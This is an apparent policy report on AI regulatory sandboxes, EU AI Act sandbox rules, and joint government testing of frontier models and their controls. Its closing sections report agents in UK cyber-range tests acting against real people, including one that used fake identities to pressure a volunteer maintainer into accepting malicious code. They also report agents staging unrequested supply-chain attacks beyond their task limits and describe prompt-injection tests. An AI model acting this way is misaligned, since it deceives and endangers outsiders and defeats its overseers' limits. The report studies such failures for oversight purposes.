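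RegLab is a close existing example of an international AI sandbox. Officials from several states examine the same case, talk to the companies and publish joint findings, with help from the agency that many people want to copy. RegLab avoided the differing national entry rules that held back applicants to GFIN, the network of financial regulators, because a hypothetical power plant needs no licence anywhere. But because the plant is hypothetical, RegLab has produced no test result that one regulator could accept from another, so it has not yet tried step 3 of the path to an international agency.

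RegLab has no authority. The OECD NEA states that RegLab does not provide a shortcut through existing procedures, permanently change regulation, or endorse any technology. A participating company still has to convince its own regulator. RegLab's officials do not inspect plants or look for undeclared activity, and they depend on what participants choose to bring to the workshop.

Cooperation in RegLab is also easier because its seven members are the United States and six of its military allies. China and Russia, which both build and export reactors, are not members. RegLab therefore offers little evidence on whether states that distrust one another could run a joint trial, especially one that required them to show each other a real system.

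Here a national sandbox did grow into an international one, but the international agencies came first. The NEA and the IAEA had existed for decades and could provide staff, contacts and a meeting place, so the case does not show that sandboxes can lead to a new agency. There is some progress on common standards (step 4). ONR and the Environment Agency fed the results of the 2023 pilot into a paper on AI principles that the British, American and Canadian regulators published in 2024. These principles are broad and non-binding, and it is hard to know which of them the three regulators would have written without the pilot.

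### The AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) went further than the nuclear regulators by having companies run actual products. Its sandbox for medical AI, the AI Airlock, had a pilot phase from April 2024 to March 2025. About 40 companies and other applicants applied in a two-week window, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). More than three quarters were companies with 50 employees or fewer. The MHRA interviewed nine applicants and chose five, one of which dropped out when it became insolvent.

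The Airlock used three settings. In simulations, experts discussed a problem around a table. In virtual tests, companies ran their AI on real or synthetic data in digital environments they supplied. In real-world tests, the AI ran in a hospital alongside doctors, using anonymised patient data, but nobody used its output to make decisions about patients. This third setting would suit many trials of AI controls, because the system runs under ordinary working conditions without affecting patients' care.

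**SmartGuideline**, by AutoMedica, answers medical questions with a language model that bases its answers on relevant passages it looks up in official clinical guidelines. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to prevent hallucinations, which are statements the model makes up. On 436 questions, SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations, while a baseline model produced 23, or about 5%.

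The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and many sandbox trials lack a baseline like this one. If the two systems differed only in whether they looked things up, retrieval very probably caused it. By the rule of three, SmartGuideline's true rate could still be as high as 0.7%, or about one answer in 150. Questions that the guidelines don't cover might be harder. The MHRA accepts that hallucinations may be too rare to appear before a product goes on sale, and recommends guidance that emphasises monitoring afterwards.

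In a test of synthetic data for Philips's **AutoImpression**, a language model generated 4,000 artificial radiology reports, and both people and another language model assessed their quality. The MHRA worried that a model judging another model's work might reinforce its errors instead of catching them. Developers who use one AI system to monitor another face the same problem. If the hospital's engineers had built the monitor from the same model as the agent, both might misread the same dose.

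OncoFlow, a company with a cancer product of the same name, tried several ways of explaining what a model had done, including plain-language statements and measures of which information most influenced the result. Experts at a workshop found these promising but wanted the regulator to say what kind of explanation doctors, patients and officials each need.

**FAMOS**, by Newton's Tree, is the closest of the four to an AI control. It monitors other companies' medical AI in use, looking for poor data, declining performance and doctors who rely on the AI too readily. Participants in the trial reviewed 180 reports at two hospitals and found a pattern of over-reliance at one of them. This finding is useful because doctors' agreement with the AI can look like evidence that it works well. The finding does not show how many other problems FAMOS would miss.

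#### From findings to guidance

The MHRA wanted the Airlock to lead to changes in the rules. It recommended guidance on the quality of synthetic data, on explanations for different users, and on who should monitor an AI system once it is in service. But the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page says the reports from both phases are not formal guidance. The MHRA passed the findings to a National Commission set up to advise it on regulating AI in healthcare. The published results are therefore mainly recommendations, and the Airlock's influence will depend on which of them the MHRA adopts.

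Some changes that followed the Airlock pilot had other origins. After the pilot ended, a separate programme produced a report on synthetic data that addresses one of the Airlock's recommendations. New requirements for monitoring medical devices after sale also took effect after the pilot, but they were already in preparation when the participants discussed them.

The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven technologies, including AI that takes notes for doctors, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* describes three areas of regulatory difficulty that the technologies were chosen to explore. According to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the MHRA helped set the hypotheses and advised on methods, but the companies ran all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results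 themselves. Outsiders should therefore treat the figures as the companies' evidence.

The pilot was also short. The MHRA selected the companies in November 2024 and testing ended the following March, a period that also included planning. In the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), officials called the results a snapshot of the companies' continuing work to validate their products.

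### How far a case report can go

A single example can prove that a rule has a gap. Britain's medical device regulations do not define whether, or how, a company can use synthetic data as evidence of compliance, and this would be true even if Philips were the only company that wanted to do so. But MHRA used the word "gap" for anything that could be improved, from unclear wording to loopholes in legislation. It also examined only the five to ten most relevant documents for each problem, so it probably missed some gaps.

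Case reports can also show that a procedure is workable, since people have already followed it. In the British nuclear pilot, organisers first met companies and regulators separately, which made both more willing to voice their concerns. After the second sandbox, ONR promised that an independent team would make any later regulatory decisions, so the officials who had explored an idea with a company would not rule on it. A foreign regulator can copy either arrangement without trusting a test result.

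A regulator that needs another grant, or a contribution from the companies it supervises, has a reason to call its sandbox a success. ONR notes that government grants do not always arrive when the industry needs a sandbox, and is considering industry funding instead. One of the AI Airlock's four official objectives was to secure funding for future years. Both regulators are nonetheless frank about the limits of their trials.

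Rates and causes are much harder to establish from a handful of cases. The MHRA lists tiredness, time pressure, distraction and experience as factors in the over-reliance at the hospital that FAMOS monitored. All four are plausible, but two hospitals are too few to separate the effects of these factors. ONR says its second sandbox helped speed up the safe use of AI, but it reports no comparison group. It plans to review the sandbox in early 2027 with the partners who took part.

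In 2023 the nuclear regulators advised operators to assume that an AI system's training data were inadequate for a new operation unless someone could show otherwise. In 2026 ONR added that a new application would require reassessing the system's whole safety argument, though general lessons from the earlier application might make this quicker. If a result needs that much checking before it can be applied to a new use within Britain, a foreign regulator has good reason not to accept it without further checks. States could more easily share testing methods and lists of evidence to request, then repeat the tests on their own data.

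## What state AI sandboxes have done so far

The nuclear and medical regulators ran their sandboxes by choice, and no other country had to act on the results. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires every member state to have an AI sandbox and gives the resulting reports some legal weight in all 27 countries. These provisions amount to step 3 of the path to an agency, in which states accept one another's results, but most of the EU's sandboxes are still being set up. The programmes outside Europe have other aims.

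### The EU's duty and the relief it offers

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to have at least one national AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027. A state can run its own, share one with other member states, or join an existing one that serves its companies equally well. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extended the original deadline by a year. It appeared in the Official Journal only nine days before that deadline.

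As elsewhere, a trial starts with a sandbox plan. The European Commission's *Article 58* requires authorities to answer applicants within three months. It also bars them from charging small firms, except for exceptional costs in some cases.

Article 57 protects sandbox participants from some fines but contains no general waiver of the Act's requirements. Under the amended text, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* reproduces, authorities may not fine a participant under the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. This protection covers fines under another law only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped to supervise the trial and gave guidance. A hospital testing a monitor on patients' records would therefore want the data protection authority involved from the start. Anyone the trial injures can still claim damages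 from the participant.

Participants are protected from fines only if they follow the sandbox plan, so a regulator can use the plan to make them report failures. If the plan requires a hospital to report every missed order within a day, a hospital that hides one risks a fine. However, the protection may help the first participants little. The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), so some companies will enter a sandbox before all the rules they are testing against apply.

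Any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that a trial reveals must be reduced. If that is impossible, the authority can suspend the tests or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. At the invented hospital, the failure in week nine would have led to a repair rather than expulsion, because the engineers could fix it.

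The Act lists five objectives for its sandboxes: legal certainty, shared best practice, innovation, regulatory learning and faster access to the market. Safety is not among them. The authorities must help identify risks and examine how well the measures against them work, which leaves room for testing an AI control. But a trial could meet all five objectives without anyone trying to make a safeguard fail.

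### Testing on real people

Real-world tests can take place inside or outside a sandbox. Inside one, the authority and the company agree on safeguards, and since the 2026 amendment the plan for the test has been part of the sandbox plan. Article 59 also lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves a substantial public interest, such as health, and anonymous or synthetic data would not be adequate. They must keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete them afterwards.

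Article 60 applies to tests outside a sandbox. The company sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company may go ahead, unless national law requires explicit approval. The test can last up to six months and be extended once, by up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent, qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the AI system's decisions.

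Article 60 originally covered a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment. The 2026 amendment extends it to AI in products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests in sectors with their own safety regimes, including cars, trains and aircraft. It keeps many of Article 60's conditions but drops the one that decisions be reversible, presumably because actions such as a car braking cannot be undone.

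A company that only wants data from real use can get them through this second route, without a sandbox, and then no authority writes an exit report. Companies that expect a favorable report therefore have more reason to choose the sandbox than companies that don't, which affects the quality of the evidence.

### What an exit report is worth

If the company asks, the authority must provide written proof of the activities the company carried out successfully, in addition to its exit report. The company may then use both documents in a conformity assessment, although they cannot replace it. The assessors must take them "positively into account" to speed up the procedure to a reasonable extent.

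Outsiders may see mostly successes, because a company can withhold an unfavourable report from them. The company decides whether to show the report to an assessor. The Commission and the European AI Board, on which the member states sit, may read it only if the company agrees, and it becomes public only if the company and the authority both explicitly agree.

Annual reports are a partial remedy. Each authority must report to the AI Office and the Board on results, incidents and lessons, and publish the report or an abstract online. The first report is due a year after a sandbox opens, so a country that opens its sandbox at the August 2027 deadline need not report until August 2028. An abstract might mention that a monitor failed without giving the number of attempts or the version, and a foreign regulator would need both.

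Article 58 requires the Commission to ensure that participation in any member state's sandbox "is mutually and uniformly recognised and carries the same legal effects across the Union". This applies to participation, which an assessor can recognise without believing the result. Suppose the Spanish authority reports that the monitor held back 97 of 100 faulty orders. An assessor in Finland must take the report into account as if a Finnish authority had written it, but she can still ask how the monitor handles orders in Finnish and refuse the certificate if it handles them badly.

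Recognition also makes differences in how countries test more serious. One authority may plant hundreds of faulty orders while another only reads the manufacturer's documents, yet their reports have the same legal effect. Marcelin sees a risk that companies will look for a lenient sandbox, and a report from the most lenient country would help them in all 27 countries.

### Common rules and an EU-level sandbox

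The Commission responded to this problem with an implementing regulation, a set of detailed rules that applies directly in every member state. It published a draft in December 2025, and the EDPS (2026), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, commented on it in March 2026. The Commission adopted the final version, Regulation 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian record of EU legislation. That left national authorities less than nine months until the deadline.

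Under the new rules, applicants must show that their system is not yet on the market or has changed so much that it needs a new check, according to Newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report. The second condition suits AI systems well, since a new underlying model can invalidate old test results. Unchanged systems already on the market do not qualify, so investigating one that has begun to fail in use falls to the market surveillance authority rather than a sandbox.

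It is uncertain how far the regulation will bring methods into line, because Article 58 tells the Commission to streamline procedures across the EU but also to leave national authorities as much flexibility as possible. Common application forms are easier to achieve than common methods, as the financial regulators found in their cross-border trials. Under the article, sandboxes should also help develop tools for testing accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and measures that reduce risk. Using the same set of planted errors in every sandbox would make results easier to compare than using the same form would.

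The 2026 amendment also allows, but doesn't require, the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for the AI systems that the Office supervises itself. These are systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same group, such as the big developers' own chatbots and agents, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions, so if the hospital's agent counted as a medical device, for example, it would stay with the national authority even if a frontier developer had built it.

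This is the most likely way for frontier developers to enter an EU sandbox. But small and medium-sized firms, and those just above that size, get priority over the largest developers. A sandbox also tests an AI system before it goes on the market, whereas a frontier model's risks may begin while its developer is still using it internally. The recognition clause mentions only sandboxes run by member states and by the EDPS. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, which marks the 2026 changes, still has the old wording of this clause. The gap may not matter much, because under the amendment the AI Office counts as a national authority where relevant.

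On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a separate recommendation to the member states that covers sandboxes in every field. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The member states agreed on it in December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*. The recommendation is not binding, but it encourages cross-border sandboxes, under agreements that divide responsibilities between the authorities, and joint guidance on how to evaluate a sandbox. Agreed evaluation methods would fill a gap in Article 57, and the AI authorities could adopt them without waiting for another law.

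### Spain's pilot and the other member states

Spain's Royal Decree 817/2023 created an AI sandbox in November 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, so participants would practise meeting requirements that were not yet binding. The sandbox was open to general-purpose systems and foundation models as well as high-risk applications. Officials were to weigh, among other things, how innovative, mature and explainable each system was, which favours well-prepared companies.

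The sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 AI systems, all of them high-risk under the Act, meaning they serve a sensitive purpose such as recruitment or are a safety component of a regulated product. It relied heavily on self-assessment. Participants checked their own systems against the requirements, with advice from officials and experts.

In December 2025 the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published 16 guides based on its sandbox, on subjects such as risk management, human oversight, logging, cybersecurity and incident reporting. They are the most substantial product of any sandbox linked to the AI Act, and regulators elsewhere in Europe could already use them. The guides advise companies on how to comply, but they do not include figures on how often human overseers in the 12 trials caught mistakes. Spain does not appear to have published exit reports with such figures.

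The guides give some support to step 4, the claim that trials lead to common standards. They came out of a trial, and they serve as interim guidance while the European standards bodies work on official technical standards. But they are one country's advice, and the Act had already settled most of what they explain.

For the other member states, Marcelin cites an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern. Spain had the only working sandbox. Five members were setting one up, four had declared that they would, and 16 had not announced any plans, which leaves one member unaccounted for. The count is more than a year old and predates the common rules, so more sandboxes may well have opened since. Some members without a working sandbox also had related experience. Germany's Federal Network Agency has rehearsed the procedure in a simulated sandbox, and the French data protection authority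 ran its own scheme before the AI Act required one.

The postponement has given latecomers time to learn from Spain. It has also delayed any test of mutual recognition, which can't happen until two countries have working sandboxes and a company wants to use an exit report from one in the other.

### Singapore: outside testers

In February 2025, Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms, and each pair decided which risks mattered for the company's application and how to measure them. The pilot suspended no rules, and Singapore has no general AI law from which a company would need relief. The pilot instead offered participants expert testing and a chance to influence later standards.

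This is hardly a regulatory sandbox by a strict definition, because participants did not need to have an unresolved legal question. It still provides stronger evidence about AI systems than a trial in which companies assess themselves, because the testers did not work for the companies that built the applications. However, the deployer helped choose the test, and a testing firm that hopes for repeat business may not want to embarrass a client.

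The organisers published their conclusions in May 2025, with accounts of individual tests. They advised testers to start from the risks of the particular application, and warned that suitable test data seldom exist beforehand. They also recommended examining the steps inside an application as well as its final output. Finally, they thought language models could be useful for grading other models' answers if people check the grading carefully.

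In July 2025 the organisers turned the pilot into a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It gives more attention to AI agents and to two failures that directly concern controls: leaks of confidential data, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the AI system in a document or web page that it reads. A tester can test a safeguard against deliberate attack by planting such instructions and counting how often the application follows them. But the published lessons are mostly about how to test, and give a foreign regulator little from which to calculate a failure rate.

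### Utah and Texas: relaxed rules

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created an AI office that can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies. An agreement may exempt a company from a state rule, reduce a fine, or give the company time to correct a violation before the state imposes a penalty. The first agreement went to ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. While studying such products, the office also helped prepare a state law, passed in 2025, that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts what companies may do with users' data. The sandbox programme thus contributed to a binding rule that adds protection, whereas most earlier examples loosened rules. But the office drew on a wider study, so the law can't be credited to results from the ElizaChat trial.

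A second agreement, announced in January 2026, closely resembles the hospital example. It lets Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each renewal. The agreement excludes controlled substances. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the AI system can issue renewals alone and passes doubtful cases to a doctor.

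Even if none of 250 renewals were dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, or about 120 in 10,000. The review also doesn't measure the system's ability to recognise a doubtful case, which is the control that matters once the doctors step back. Testing that would require planting requests that should go to a doctor and counting how many the system renews anyway.

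Texas created a broader scheme in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. Companies can test an AI system for up to 36 months without licences that state law would otherwise require, and the attorney general may not prosecute them for breaking a rule the state has waived. The state cannot waive the act's core prohibitions, such as the one on AI designed to encourage self-harm. Participants must send the state quarterly reports on the system's performance, how they are addressing risks, and user feedback. These reports could become useful evidence on controls, but the companies write them, and no results from a Texas trial appear to be public yet.

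Relief granted by a state also applies only within that state. Utah cannot waive federal law, and a company with a Utah agreement has no right to operate on the same terms in Texas. The two states are in the same country and have similar aims, but neither recognises the other's sandbox.

### British plans and Dubai's launch

In October 2025 the UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would extend the idea of the AI Airlock to other parts of the economy. Officials would temporarily modify rules that hinder the use of AI in fields such as healthcare, transport and professional services. If a trial went well, the government could make the change permanent more quickly than through ordinary legislation. It consulted on whether one central body or the individual regulators should run the trials, and promised that they would not modify some protections, including fundamental rights and workers'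 rights.

The proposal would test a change in the law as much as a product, so a good design would compare outcomes under the old and new rules. A government that has announced a reform as pro-growth will be tempted to count new products and investment instead, as the studies of financial sandboxes did. Companies would also know that officials were watching during the trial, but a permanent change would remain in force after that scrutiny ended.

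Dubai launched an AI sandbox in 2026, a sign that the model is spreading beyond Europe, North America and East Asia. A launch shows that a government wants to attract AI companies, but it does not yet show whether their controls work.

### Controls, frontier models and acceptance abroad

| Programme | Relief | Has it tested an AI control? | Do frontier models take part? | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
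| Spain, under EU rules | None needed in the pilot; later no fines for good-faith participants | No published test | No, 12 high-risk applications | Guides for companies |
| Singapore | None | In part, through tests of leaks and prompt injection | Mainly as components of applications | Lessons and accounts of tests |
| Utah | Exemptions, lower fines, time to correct | Doctors check early renewals, but no published catch rate | No known case | Little on outcomes |
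| Texas | Waived state rules for up to 36 months | No published test | No known case | None known |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Temporary changes to rules, as proposed | No published test | No known case | None known |

None of these programmes appears to have published the information most needed for step 1: how many times testers tried to get past a control, how many attempts succeeded, and which version they tested. Singapore comes closest because its testers set out to find faults. In the other schemes, officials mostly ask whether a product is legal or useful.

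Sandboxes have mostly involved frontier models only indirectly. Many applications in a sandbox run on a large developer's model, but the trial covers the application, and the developer doesn't have to give anyone access to the model. Singapore came closer to testing the models themselves in October 2023, when Google, Microsoft and Anthropic joined an earlier sandbox for evaluating generative AI. Its main purpose was to build a common catalogue of tests, and no government made permission to release a model depend on it. Officials who want to examine an unreleased frontier model use AI security institutes, not sandboxes.

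No regulator is known to have dropped one of its own tests because of another state's AI sandbox. Singapore has done some of the groundwork for accepting foreign test results. It worked with the US standards agency to compare its AI Verify testing framework, item by item, with the American framework for managing AI risks. Companies can use the comparison to see which requirements overlap, which saves paperwork, but either country can still question any particular result.

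The EU's recognition clause will probably produce the first real case of one member state using another's sandbox results. If one of the 12 companies in Spain takes an exit report to an assessor in another member state, the assessor will have to take it into account. The interesting detail will be which tests the assessor then decides to skip.

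## Government tests of frontier AI models and their controls

AI security institutes do the testing that state sandboxes mostly leave out. Three of them have run the same tests on the same frontier model and compared their scores. This is the closest anyone has come to trying step 3 of the path to an agency, in which states accept one another's results. In the summer of 2026, some tests of AI agents harmed or targeted outsiders. Any future sandbox for such agents will have to prevent this.

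### Access by consent

An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing that access. Testers with the most limited access can only send questions and read the answers, while those with deeper access can inspect the model's internal workings. Adan and colleagues cite one standard for third-party evaluation that requires, at minimum, open-ended questioning, enough computing power and time, and freedom for testers to choose their methods and present their results.

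As a "trusted testing partner", the UK AI Security Institute can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to stop people from using a model for hacking, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Testers can then learn what the model can do, but to learn whether the filters work, they have to leave them on and attack them. An exit report on a frontier model would have to state which test they ran, because a regulator can learn little about the model's capabilities from a test of its filters, or vice versa.

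The institute has evaluated the capabilities and, separately, the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the model might do worse against a company whose staff respond to alarms.

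The institutes vary in what they publish. In its incident report, the UK institute named two developers' models and gave the number of runs for each. It didn't describe its agreements with the developers, so readers can't tell whether either company could have delayed the report or asked for changes. Outsiders also can't repeat the test, because the developers don't sell the models in the configurations the institute used.

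### The pilot of 2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024 on Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. They chose easy public benchmarks because they wanted to compare their methods, and recorded the settings each team used. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the scores.

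| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems, first results (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School maths problems, after debugging (% correct) | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (score out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, the first results differed by 6.5 percentage points. The British and American teams reported margins of error of about half a point, so chance could not explain the gap. The three teams shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After they corrected these differences, the gap shrank to 1.6 points.

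The larger gap in reading comprehension scores came from deliberate differences in how the teams instructed the model. The American testers asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other teams used basic ones. None of the three scores is wrong, but the American one is closer to the model's best performance, and the other two may be closer to what a casual user would get.

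If a law had required 95% on the maths problems, the first results would have had the same model passing in the United States and failing in Britain and Singapore. After the debugging, it would also have passed in Singapore, but it would still have failed in Britain by 0.2 percentage points. States that want to accept one another's results must therefore agree on the software and settings as well as the benchmark and the pass mark.

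The pilot is the best direct evidence for step 3, and is moderately encouraging. Three governments got different results, found out why within weeks, and largely removed the difference where they had meant to do the same thing. But they could do this only because they showed each other everything. If the model had been secret, or the governments had been rivals, each might have withheld its logs and blamed the others for the discrepancy.

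### Later exercises

In the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, the institutes tested two downloadable models in ten languages to see whether they would still refuse harmful requests outside English. To save time, the institutes agreed beforehand on a common set-up for the cybersecurity part. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made the results faster to review.

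Singapore ran the language tests for everyone. Japan and Australia then repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing environment affected the results, which was the part of the exercise most like a replication. The executive summary of the full account, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), gives findings on safeguards, refusals and grading, but none on how closely the repeated tests agreed.

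Translation changed some of the tests. In one prompt, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds innocent. Laws also differed between countries. Canadian reviewers noted that a test of whether a model would reproduce T. S. Eliot's poetry made no sense in Canada, where his copyright expired in 2016. A model that recited *The Waste Land* could therefore fail in one country and pass in another, even if both graded it correctly.

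The institutes also used a language model to grade the answers, and people checked its grades. The model and the people disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The model often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

Participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK carried out the third exercise, on AI agents, in 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. The part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information gave agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction, much like the prompt injections in Singapore's sandbox. The larger of two models behaved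 safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller in about 23%.

Those percentages depend heavily on the grader. Grades from two language models differed from human grades on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the model, and human graders also disagreed with each other. Some tasks were open to interpretation because it was unclear, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising them. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on such cases before a test. The faulty orders at the invented hospital are much easier to grade, because the testers know which dose is wrong. For regulators who want comparable results, it would help to start with controls that have such clear answers.

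A model can also appear safe because it lacks the ability to complete a harmful task. The Canadian team noticed that agents often completed only part of a harmful task in Farsi after completing all of it in English, because they failed to operate the translated tools. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

In the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia first ran the same baseline tests on two openly released models, and each then changed different settings. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most, while removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. Faults in the test environment were common. In one task, a wrong file name caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail for a reason unrelated to the agent's ability.

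Even a careful joint report can contain a mistake that matters to a regulator. In their statistical analysis, Seah and colleagues found that model E did worse when its output was more random, while model F was unaffected. Their list of key findings swaps the two models. A second institute with the original data could settle which version is right, but someone who read only the summary could set up the next test wrongly.

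#### Who could repeat the tests

Adan and colleagues examined the roles of all ten member institutes in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, and most of the others supplied translations, graded answers or helped with the analysis. Kenya first graded answers and later wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation, but there is no record of it running a model. The EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

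This division of labour is efficient, but it weakens the exercises as evidence for step 3. A country that graded Singapore's output has not checked whether Singapore ran the test properly. If only two or three members have the equipment and access to run a test, the rest have to trust them, as UN members without an institute already have to. An international body could reduce this dependence by giving each member computing time and letting it choose some of the test cases.

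The United States helped lead the pilot but did not take part in the third exercise, although the participants used its version of one cybersecurity benchmark. China has not taken part in any of the three. Cooperation has since continued on a smaller scale. In June 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) published a joint evaluation with its Korean counterpart on agents that leak data during ordinary use, without being attacked.

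All three exercises mainly tested how models behave. None tested a separate control, such as a monitor that stops an agent or a way to shut it down. The exercises show that some states can work out why their results differ, but not that they will accept each other's results, because no regulator used a result to let a product onto the market.

### The UK runs of July 2026

In 2026, some AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet during a test that the UK institute had meant to be routine. The agents were trying to solve hacking challenges in two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system, and they discovered the agents' actions when they read the logs. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and the institute disclosed the incident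 a week later.

The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the code. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American reported that the institute considered this its clearest example yet of an agent showing sustained, possibly deceptive behaviour towards a real person without being instructed to.

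Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent. But this figure pools seven models that differed a great deal. Of the 19 actions, two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 came from nine runs of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
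| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The clean record of the five other models is weak evidence about any one of them, because they averaged fewer than nine runs each.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the table suggests, but nobody can calculate how much larger without knowing which runs influenced which.

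The rates apply only to this configuration. The institute had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the agent's limits. In others, the agent had everything it needed and exceeded its limits anyway. OpenAI stated that the instructions identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. According to the institute, nobody had specifically told the agents not to manipulate people or misuse the internet connection, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions.

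Because the classifiers were off, the runs could not show whether they work. The institute could test this by running the same challenge with and without the classifiers on a closed network. If Mythos 5 misbehaves in 21% of runs without them, testers would need about 185 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that the classifiers halve the rate. That is more than four times as many as the institute ran with this model.

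The institute's openness is good evidence for step 2, trust in the result. It published an embarrassing failure of its own, including the number of runs, and plans an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A foreign government can learn more from this than from a report of a test that went well. But the institute's own staff found the incident and decided which actions to count, so outsiders will have better grounds for trust once METR has examined the logs.

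### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the institute reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The test was fully simulated this time, so no real person could be a target, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were again off. In 29.2% of runs Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others will install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its simulated targets were outside the task's limits. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

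In Astra's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, OpenAI however described Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, automated checks flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. That is roughly one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol.

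Both results can be correct. Most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, but a hard hacking challenge may give it a strong reason. The institute also counted completed attacks, and a more skilled model will complete more of the attacks it starts. Astra could therefore start fewer attacks than Sol but complete more. Socket, which sells software security tools, warns that Astra's better behaviour in OpenAI's tests does not establish that it will respect its limits everywhere.

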